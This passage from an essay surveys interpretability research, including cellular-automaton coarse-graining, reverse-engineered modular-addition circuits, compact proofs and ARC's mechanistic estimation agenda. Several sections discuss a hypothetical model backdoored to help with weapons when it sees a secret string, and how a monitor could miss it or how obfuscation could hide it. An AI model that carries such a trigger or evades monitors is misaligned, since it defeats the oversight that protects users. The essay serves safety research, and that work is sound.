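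Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, did much better with a search that builds summaries one pattern at a time and abandons each as soon as it leads to a contradiction. Suppose the program is looking for a way to coarse-grain Rule 196 into Rule 192 with blocks of two, and has assigned white to 00 and black to 01. If the blocks are 00, 01 and 00, two steps of Rule 196 leave the middle block as 01, which is black. But under Rule 192, a black cell between two white cells becomes white. The program can therefore reject every summary that includes those two choices.

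With this method, Song and Grochow used an ordinary laptop to check all pairs of elementary rules with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new coarse-grainings with blocks of five or six cells and none with blocks of seven. They had no way to prove that larger blocks would yield nothing more. A block of seven cells is also tiny compared with a language model.

Researchers who start with a named concept such as honesty avoid most of this search. They risk using a method that returns a direction even when the model has no single variable matching the name. They can also settle for approximate laws, which Israeli and Goldenfeld could not easily do because a cell is either black or white. But the errors in an approximate law can accumulate when a model runs many times in succession. If a law predicts the summary correctly for 99% of tokens and can't recover from a mistake, it has about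 a 5% chance of staying correct through a 300-token answer.

### Averages and rare failures

Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of the average case to strict bounds on the worst case, and they expect their theory to break down in some special cases. That is sensible for a theory of training, but it's a problem for safety. Suppose a law predicts how often a model gives harmful answers to within 0.1 percentage points. A failure that affects one prompt in a million changes the average by 0.0001 percentage points, a thousandth of that margin, so the law would be equally accurate whether or not the failure existed.

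Hendrycks and Hiscott warn that short explanations of mechanisms can lose edge cases, but the same warning applies to their own approach. A direction computed from average differences is also a compression, and it depends on which examples the researcher averaged.

But large-scale laws can cover rare events. Rule 146's coarse law, for example, holds for every possible starting row. If three black cells in a row were the dangerous event, the law would show exactly which starting rows lead to it at steps 3, 6, 9 and so on. This works because the summary keeps the dangerous event separate from everything else and the law has no exceptions, but nobody has a law like that for a language model's harmful answers.

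Without one, a large-scale variable may still be useful as an alarm. In the earlier example, a model helps with weapons only when the prompt contains a secret string of ten letters. A score for "about to refuse" would look normal on ordinary prompts, so its average would never reveal the string. But when someone typed the string, the score might fall before the model wrote anything, and a monitor could stop the answer. The monitor would have to check every run, and it would fail if the string changed the answer without changing the score.

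## The case for reverse-engineering mechanisms

Reverse engineers want to find the steps that produce a dangerous answer, while a monitor only has to detect it. They are optimistic mainly because memorisation can't explain a network's success on new inputs. The network must have captured some regularity in the data, and whatever captures it is somewhere in the weights.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call their version of this argument the Explanatory View Hypothesis. It holds that a network that generalises contains an implicit explanation of its own outputs, made up of the things it represents and the computations it performs on them, and that researchers can extract this explanation. A network trained on random data, by contrast, may memorise the data but has no regularity to learn.

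The hypothesis gives researchers something definite to look for, but they may not understand what they find. The network that drew the skull in disconnected pieces had captured regularities too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a model might rely on "alien concepts" that affect its behaviour but that nobody could translate into human terms. They offer no argument that such concepts are rare, and invite others to prove or refute it.

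In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that he wants the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI models, which would reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power and how users might get around its safeguards. Developers would scan a model, try to correct any problem, and scan it again. Amodei thought this would very likely be possible within five to ten years, and said Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He thinks talking to a model is a poor way to find out whether it deceives people, and compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

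A scan would not require a complete explanation of the model, just as a doctor can find a tumour without knowing how the brain produces speech. But it would have to find problems nobody had thought to look for, which no study of a single circuit does.

### What counts as a mechanism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four requirements for a mechanistic explanation. It must concern the network itself, not the surrounding software that samples tokens or gives the model tools. It must also refer to things that are really in the network, follow an unbroken chain of causes from input to output, and be something an experiment could disprove. "The model answers 'Madrid' because its developers wanted correct answers" may be true, but it gives the developers' purpose and leaves out the steps between the prompt and the answer.

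They also adopt Jacqueline Harding's test of whether a pattern of activity represents something. If a pattern represents Spain, for example, it should appear when the text is about Spain, and removing it should make the model worse at questions about Spain. Copying it into a run about Portugal should make the model more likely to answer as if the question were about Spain. A pattern that merely accompanies mentions of Spain would fail the last two checks.

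The first requirement has a drawback, because an explanation of the network alone may not account for what the whole system does when a model runs thousands of times in succession or several agents work together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, and also point out that the right amount of detail depends on the purpose. An explanation that is good enough for steering a model may be too rough to support a guarantee, while a perfectly precise one would include a lot of noise.

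### Easier to study than a brain

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a note by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, lists several advantages of studying neural networks over studying brains, besides readable weights and exactly repeatable runs. Researchers can record how every unit responds to millions of inputs, and can switch off any unit or set it to any value. They can also study the same network as their colleagues. Anyone can examine the unit that detects cars in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, whereas neuroscientists soon lose access to any neuron they find. Image networks also reuse the same weights across the picture, so the early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct units, compared with about 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain.

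*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes how Olah's team used this access to trace a curve-detecting circuit through five layers and about 50,000 parameters. Units that respond to simple edges feed units that respond to rough lines, which feed units for lines and slight curves, and these combine into curve detectors. To check that the detectors weren't responding only to a few familiar curved objects, the team tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fills. One member then built a copy by choosing the weights by hand, and it responded much like the original.

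The hand-built copy is strong evidence of understanding, because someone who had misunderstood the circuit would be unlikely to build a copy that worked. A few sentences also summarise 50,000 numbers, which suggests a shortcut, though a smaller one than it seems because nobody could build the copy from those sentences alone.

Kästner and Crook argue that knowing a system's mechanisms helps people anticipate failures. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary testing had not revealed this problem. Researchers found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and makes similar ones easy to predict.

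### Adding numbers on a circle

The standard example of reverse engineering is a small network that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, with 113 wrapping around to 0. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network quickly memorised these and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

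Nanda and colleagues then worked out a method the network appeared to use. We can follow it by adding 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°.

1. Turn each number into an angle and record its cosine and sine. For 9, the angle A is 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1. For 5, the angle B is 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5.
2. Add the angles using two trigonometric identities:
   - cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
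   - sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87
3. Score each possible answer, with angle C, by cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C. The answer 2 is at 60° and scores 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. The highest score wins.

The real network places the numbers on five circles. On a circle with frequency k, adding one to a number moves it k/113 of the way round. The score for an answer c to the sum a + b is

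Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52,

where αₖ is the weight given to each circle. A single circle would not separate the answers well. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by eight has moved 8 × 14 = 112 places around a circle of 113, which is almost all the way back. It scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. If all five circles count equally, the right answer gets 5 and this wrong one gets about 1.4.

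Several tests supported this account. The formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's 113³ (about 1.4 million) scores. In the layer after attention, 433 of the 512 units closely followed formulas that each used a single frequency, and replacing the units' activity with the values from these formulas didn't change the network's accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores seriously harmed its performance, while removing everything else reduced its loss, a measure of error, by 70%. The formula is therefore incomplete, because the network must also contain something that makes its answers slightly worse.

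The formula also helped explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would have done at different points in training with only the five frequencies. The circular method developed gradually while performance on new pairs stayed poor. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed the memorised answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma et al., 2023) accounts for the change by comparing the efficiency of the memorising and generalising circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not count this explanation as mechanistic, because efficiency is a hypothesised measure and not something in the network.

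### Rival accounts of the same task

Nanda and colleagues said they had fully reverse-engineered the network's algorithm, but other researchers soon disagreed about the middle step. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that some networks average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). Zhong's group called this method Pizza and the original one Clock.

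On the 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, and twice 7 is 14, or 2 o'clock. The point halfway between 11 and 3 lies in the direction of 1, and twice 1 is also 2. Pairs that add to 2 therefore have midpoints on the line through 1 and 7. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 9 and 3, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. Other circles can handle these cases, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another.

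This disagreement mattered beyond one small network. If networks learn unrelated methods for the same sums, understanding one network may not help us understand another, and a large model might contain several methods for a single task.

McCracken and colleagues argue that the methods are versions of the same algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each circle in the network narrows the answer to numbers that are close together on that circle, and the right answer is the one that fits all the circles best. They found that the number of circles grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of possible answers.

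In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined all the units of one frequency together in the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the inputs to these units formed the flat disc that averaging produces, with two directions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. They conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

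If they are right, Nanda and colleagues' account is correct about the beginning and end of the computation but wrong about the middle, even though it passed demanding tests. The network still places numbers on circles and scores answers with cosines. The account would be only a partial success by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, which requires an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps. The correction is also encouraging, because the rival networks would have more in common than people had thought.

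A similar dispute arose over networks trained to combine shuffles. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, and any two shuffles done in a row have the same effect as a single shuffle, which the network must identify. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that such networks represent each shuffle as a matrix, or grid of numbers, and multiply the matrices. Modular addition would be a special case in which the matrices are rotations. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiments for five and six cards and concluded instead that the networks sort shuffles into sets called cosets, such as the 24 shuffles that move the top card to third place.

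Researchers had complete access to these tiny networks and knew exactly what task the networks performed, which they seldom know for a language model, yet they still disagreed about the mechanism.

### Recognising the mathematics

In *Automation Without Understanding*, Park (2026) argues that researchers could decode the addition network only because they already knew Fourier analysis, the mathematics of breaking patterns into waves. Someone without that training could have looked at the same weights and seen no order.

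For example, when researchers used the same waves as for addition to analyse networks trained on modular multiplication, they found a great many frequencies and no clear method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of waves. Multiplying powers of a number only requires adding their exponents, so the numbers should be arranged by exponent instead of by size. With remainders after division by 7, for instance, the powers of 3 starting from 3⁰ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. Multiplying 4 by 5 therefore means multiplying 3⁴ by 3⁵, which gives 3⁹. Because the powers repeat every six steps, 3⁹ is equivalent to 3³, which is 6, the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. When the numbers are arranged this way, the network's activity involves only a few frequencies, and the network turns out to multiply by adding on a circle.

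Like Rule 90, the network looked tangled but had a compact description. But the example also supports Park's point, because more access to the weights would not have shown researchers how to arrange the numbers.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue that researchers can't interpret data without prior assumptions. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features automatically, are built on the assumption that only a few features are active at a time and that each corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. If a model stores something in another form, the tool may miss it or split it up. Researchers therefore have to guess what kind of structure a network contains before they can find it. Modular arithmetic was an unusually easy case because mathematicians had studied it for centuries.

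### Turning explanations into proofs

Wrong explanations can pass experimental tests, so *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposes a stricter test, which is to use the explanation to prove that a network is correct on at least a certain share of all possible inputs. The proof assumes the worst case for anything the explanation leaves open, so a bad explanation can produce a weak guarantee but never a false one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend the method in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) because it measures both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

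Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. Each network gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for every increase of one, and copies what it attends to. Even in a difficult case such as 30, 29, 29 and 29, the 30 gets about 53% of the attention, so it has the most influence.

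There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The most obvious proof is to run the network on all of them. A shorter one uses the fact that the network averages what it copies. Suppose the input is 17, 40, 5 and 8. If the network gives the right answer for every sequence made from 40 (the largest number), 8 (the last number) and at most one of the others, it must also be right for the full input. The proof therefore only needs to check these simpler sequences. Even shorter proofs use the whole explanation, including how attention grows with the size of a number.

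| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Check only simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column counts the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully if the explanation is right. Proofs that drew on more understanding were shorter, but they guaranteed less because the explanation didn't match the network perfectly. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

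These results are much stronger evidence for a shortcut in computation steps than for one in length. The full explanation is tiny compared with a table of every output, but it is hardly shorter than the network itself. The network's dimensions imply that it has only 8,320 weights, and the explanation leaves about 8,000 numbers to measure. One sentence can convey the mechanism, but a guarantee also requires those numbers. The second proof, however, establishes 95% accuracy over every input with about four million times less computation than running the network on all of them.

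Compact proofs also helped with the dispute about shuffles. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both sides had missed. The matrices rearrange a small set of vectors, much as a shuffle rearranges cards, and this explains the patterns each side had reported. For networks trained on five cards, a proof based on this explanation ran three times faster than trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. For the other 55% of networks, either the new explanation is incomplete or the proof sets too low a bound on accuracy.

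Overly cautious error bounds become a serious problem as networks grow. Gross and colleagues tried to shorten one proof by replacing each of four matrices with a simpler approximation. Each approximation was nearly right, and the errors did little harm when they combined in the actual network. But the proof had to allow for the worst possible combination, which was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee became worthless. Multiplying out the matrices would show that the errors stay small, but the proof was meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation that people could follow for why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. They suggest estimating what typically happens instead of guaranteeing a worst case.

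## The case for explanations only algorithms can use

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, wants to replace compact proofs with estimates of what typically happens. It treats the parts of a network as unrelated unless someone has found a connection, and makes its best guess on that basis. Mathematicians already reason this way about π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of its decimal digits are 3s, but nobody knows a reason for any digit to be more common than another, so a tenth is the best guess. Unlike a proof, such a guess can be wrong, and it should change if someone discovers more structure. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a trial on the small network that returns the largest of four numbers. The estimates were much closer to the network's real accuracy than the guarantees from the proofs.

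ARC doesn't require people to understand the explanations either. It expects most networks to be too complicated for that, so it wants explanations in a formal language that a program can use. An explanation could be as long as the network and just as unreadable. It would still offer a shortcut, because the program should need less computation to work out how the network behaves on average than it would take to find out by running the network.

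### Multiplying small probabilities

The main quantity that ARC wants to estimate is how often a model will do something catastrophic. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose developers have a catastrophe detector, a program that reads each of the model's answers and flags it if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one answer in a million. If the structure of the model and the detector shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a flag is

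10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Someone who ran the model and counted flags would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see one. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about a million samples each, or three million in all.

The saving depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate, and a few million samples would probably expose the error. But if the true probability were 10⁻¹², still a million times higher than the estimate, the samples would almost certainly show nothing wrong. The explanation therefore has to provide evidence for independence from the model's structure.

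### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, sets a minimum standard for such estimates. Let M(x) be the number that a network, together with any detector, returns for the input x. Sampling estimates the average of M(x) by running 1/ε² random inputs, where ε is the tolerance. Its squared error is on average ε² times the variance of M(x). According to the principle, every type of network has an estimator G that can do as well without sampling. For any weights, there is an explanation at most a constant factor longer than the weights with which G meets three conditions for every ε:

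- It runs in time O(Time(M)/ε²), which is about as long as sampling takes.
- Its squared error, (G − E[M(x)])², is at most ε² Var[M(x)].
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure.

With ε = 0.01, for instance, sampling takes 10,000 runs. If the network outputs yes for half of all inputs, the variance is 0.25, so the typical error is √(0.0001 × 0.25) = 0.005, or half a percentage point.

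A mechanistic estimator can't assume the inputs it hasn't tried are like the ones it has. Suppose a crude analysis suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator then runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but the mechanistic estimate is only 100/2ⁿ because it counts only the inputs already checked. If the network really does return 1 for every input, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, but the estimate stays wrong until someone supplies it.

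ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". This is a serious gap in the conjecture because sampling itself meets the other two conditions, so everything the principle adds depends on the undefined word. The gap matters less for judging a particular method, because anyone can check whether the method beats sampling.

The principle only requires the estimator to match sampling because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. Suppose only the first 10 of a circuit's 100 yes-or-no inputs affect its output, and the output happens to be yes for about 49% of their 1,024 combinations. An explanation can include the fact that the other 90 inputs don't matter, but the estimator still has to check the combinations. With 512 runs, it can check half of them and assume 50% for the rest. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling. With 1,024 runs, its estimate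 is exact. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, which have much more structure.

Irreducibility wouldn't refute the principle. Even if nobody can find the color of a particular cell in Rule 30 without running the automaton, a short proof shows that half the cells are black on average over random starting rows. The principle concerns averages like this one, and it lets the estimator use as much computation as running the network many times would take.

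As stated so far, however, the principle has a loophole: the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by splitting the input into a question c and a remainder x, and choosing c at random after the explanation is fixed. The condition on accuracy becomes

E_c[(G − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]],

where the subscripts show what each average or variance is taken over. If c is 60 bits long, there are about 10¹⁸ possible questions, and an explanation the size of a trillion-weight network has no room for a list of answers. It has to contain something that helps with most of them.

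### Explaining a network while it trains

The worst-case results on circuits suggest that finding an explanation of a finished network could be very hard, even if one exists. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain", in which a program builds the explanation alongside training. It uses the same random choices as the training program, updates the explanation as the weights change, and takes at most a constant factor longer than training. If it cost as much as training, developers would pay twice as much for a model, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

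Cryptography offers another reason to watch the training. Most cryptographers believe that a kind of scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. With it, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient method can tell which one a scrambled version came from. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) accepts that analysing the finished weights of a network scrambled this way would be hopeless in the worst case. But someone who had watched the training would have seen the network's structure before it was hidden. In the earlier example of a model that helps with weapons when it sees a secret string, the string might be scrambled in the finished weights, like a stored password, but it appeared in plain text in the training data.

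### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's confidence that explanations exist comes from mathematics. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a "no-coincidence principle" that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of π's digits turned out to be 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which rearrange strings of bits so that different inputs always give different outputs. The coincidence is that, in a circuit on 3n bits, no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. When n is 10, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) such inputs. If the outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 of them to do so. The chance of getting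 none would be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that flips every bit has this property for an obvious reason, since it turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that some fast program, given a circuit and a proposed explanation, can tell such reasons from nonsense. For every circuit with the property, the program must accept some explanation whose length is at most a fixed power of the circuit's size. For 99% of random circuits, it must reject every explanation. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false, so the conjecture depends on allowing the program some mistakes. Nobody has proved it, and ARC suspects that the usual axioms of mathematics can't settle it. ARC says that if the conjecture is false, it may lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and look for another research direction.

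David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plans. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) gives a possible counterexample to the informal principle. The Hadamard conjecture states that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s with that many rows in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. Matolcsi calls it awkward for a safety plan to depend on the conjecture being either false or simple to explain. No example of this kind could refute the principle, though, because someone may still find the explanation.

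### Counting surprises

Researchers also need to know when an explanation is complete. ARC's measure, surprise accounting, adds up two quantities in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so the result of a coin toss has one bit.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit that has eight yes-or-no inputs and always outputs "true". Its top and bottom halves take the same inputs and feed into one final gate. Without an explanation, the output for each of the 256 possible input combinations is as surprising as a coin toss, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

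Inspecting the final gate shows that it is an OR gate, which outputs "true" unless both inputs are false. Recording this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. Since an OR gate outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs, each output now has only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415, bits of surprise. The total falls to 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits.

The bottom half is the exact opposite of the top half, so one of them is always true. Establishing this takes 15 bits for the arrangement of the NOT gates, 7 for the AND and OR gates, and 1 for the final gate. No surprise remains, so the total is 23 bits.

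By this measure, people fully understand a network when the total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that produced the network. For instance, picking the best of 1,024 random networks is 10 bits of selection. A lookup table can count as a full explanation if a network has only memorised its data and nothing shorter accounts for its success.

### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

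In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks for testing how well anyone can explain them. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Those in the family ARC has studied longest take in a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

One of these networks has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so the second largest is the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand, which shows how the method works. After the network reads x₀ and x₁, its two hidden units hold x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, with negative values replaced by zero. For the list 3, 5, they hold 2 and 0, so the network outputs the first position. For 5, 3, they hold 0 and 2, so it outputs the second.

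The trained network does almost the same thing. Near the line where the two numbers are equal, however, it multiplies them by factors that differ by about 1 part in 2,048 before comparing them, so it can give the wrong answer when the numbers are very close. If we plot each pair of numbers as a point on a plane, the wrong answers fill two thin wedges along the diagonal, each about 1/4,096 of a radian wide. Together the wedges take up (2/4,096)/(2π) of the full circle, or about 1 in 13,000. This estimate is very close to the measured error rate and takes only a few calculations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

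ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise in this explanation: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons in other parts of the plane, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of selection in training, so it considers the network fully understood. But the method examines every region where the network behaves linearly, and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

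The next network ARC analysed has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Researchers roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by using approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region. This is the largest network that ARC describes as more or less understood.

Researchers could not fully explain a network with 432 parameters that picks out the second largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden units do. One stores the largest number before the latest one (or zero if they are all negative), and another stores how far the latest number exceeds that value, so after 3 and 7 they hold 3 and 4. Others help to work out what the largest number would be if one number were left out. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest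 number. In the list 3, 7, 5, leaving out 3 or 5 still gives 7, but leaving out 7 gives 5.

Researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But it has 22 hidden units, and they couldn't match most of the trained network's units to it. Most of the trained network's other 11 units have dense connections that the researchers didn't untangle. They also had no good way to handle the errors in their approximations, so they couldn't use what they knew to make a competitive estimate of the network's accuracy.

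ARC challenged others to match sampling at estimating the 432-parameter network's accuracy, using the same amount of computation. A method has to work on average over many slightly altered copies of the network, so one lucky guess isn't enough. Christiano (2026) announced his return as ARC's executive director in *Returning to ARC* in August 2026. In the comments, he said that explaining the AlgZoo networks would still be a huge milestone.

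A reader replied that they had already calculated the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly from its weights. Their figure, 0.953019, matched a sampled estimate to all six decimal places, but an estimate from a million runs would typically be off by about 0.0002. Getting six decimal places right would take over a hundred billion runs, so the two figures probably came from the same samples. The challenge also requires comparing the method's computation with that of sampling, which the reply doesn't do.

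### Wide networks with random weights

ARC has had much more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple layered networks that have no attention and whose weights are random, as they are when training starts. The task is to estimate the average output of one such network over random inputs, given its weights.

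For a single unit, the average output is easy to calculate without trying any inputs. Suppose a unit receives 3x₁ + 4x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum is also normal, with variance 9 + 16 = 25. If the unit replaces negative values with zero, its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 2.0.

Later layers are harder because their units' inputs are correlated and no longer exactly normal. Wu and colleagues' algorithm therefore passes statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution. In a wide network, each unit adds up many weakly related contributions, so its input is nearly normal and the higher-order corrections are small. For a network of width n and a fixed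 depth, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough error, their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers units whose response is a polynomial, but the experiments used the more common units that replace negative values with zero. At a width of 256, the best versions were around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times for four. With eight hidden layers, the algorithms did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the algorithms often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had optimised the code.

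The advantage was greatest for rare events. In one test, the algorithm estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sampled runs. Its typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000. The chance of seeing such an event in 5,695 samples is only about 1%, so sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

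This is the clearest demonstration so far that a program can learn about a network's behaviour from its weights with much less computation than running it. But it covers the case with the least to explain, because random weights have no learned structure. Depth is a problem even for random networks. In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center invited outsiders to improve the algorithms and predicted, in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, that the best method would avoid sampling altogether, but some entrants used it. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* describes an entry for 32-layer networks that samples through the first 31 layers and relies on analysis mainly at the end. For networks with 16 layers and a width of 1,024, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) combines an analytic estimate (weighted 75%) with a sampled one (25%). These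 entries don't show which approach is best, because most high-scoring entries in the first phase have no public description, according to *A technique census of Phase 1*.

### From random networks to trained ones

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step would be a way to update the estimate after each step of training. The current algorithm won't work for the inductive step because it keeps only the lowest-order departures from a normal distribution, and training can make particular high-order departures important. An explanation might list the high-order departures to track, or it might describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw.

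In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained, but it hadn't solved even that case. In June 2026, *A Mike's-Eye View* said that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which structure has to be found and used, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only while the weights are close to random.

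Christiano divides the plan into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely to be right. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of phenomena by hand and reliably explained them the same way, so he hopes that gradient descent can explain the phenomena it finds. He puts the odds of the second bet being right at "less than 50-50". Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

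The history of mathematics only weakly supports the second bet, because people mostly study phenomena they have some hope of understanding, while training selects only for performance. The 432-parameter network is a more direct test. Training found it easily, and ARC's researchers have tried hard to explain it without success. But they did much of that work by hand, so their failure doesn't rule out an automated method.

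### What counts as a brute fact

Matolcsi puts the chance of success at about 0%. His greatest worry is that some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name became president, and the full reasons for that lie in American history. An explanation of the model therefore has to include the pairing as a brute fact. But if it could also include "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a brute fact, it would be useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which brute facts to allow.

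He also worried that the search for an explanation might waste its limited computation. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its computation rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use, and never reach the parts of the model that matter for safety.

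ARC's replies have changed. Jacob Hilton, who leads research there with Christiano, at first hoped to postpone the problem of brute facts, but later agreed that no realistic application could avoid it, because any model that poses a risk will have learned from real-world data. In 2026 Christiano gave a bolder reply, that ARC must explain everything a network computes and can take only facts about the outside data as given. Those facts should be as simple as possible. The pairing of "Barack" and "Obama" qualifies, but the claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. He also no longer wants the search to choose which behaviours to explain. One explanation, roughly the size of the network, would cover everything that training put into the weights, and the estimator would work out any remaining details when someone asked about them.

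This answers Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line, but it means that ARC has to explain much more. Christiano grants that the changes make the plan look a lot more ambitious, but he thinks they move the difficulty to the earlier steps, where ARC will find out sooner whether it can succeed.

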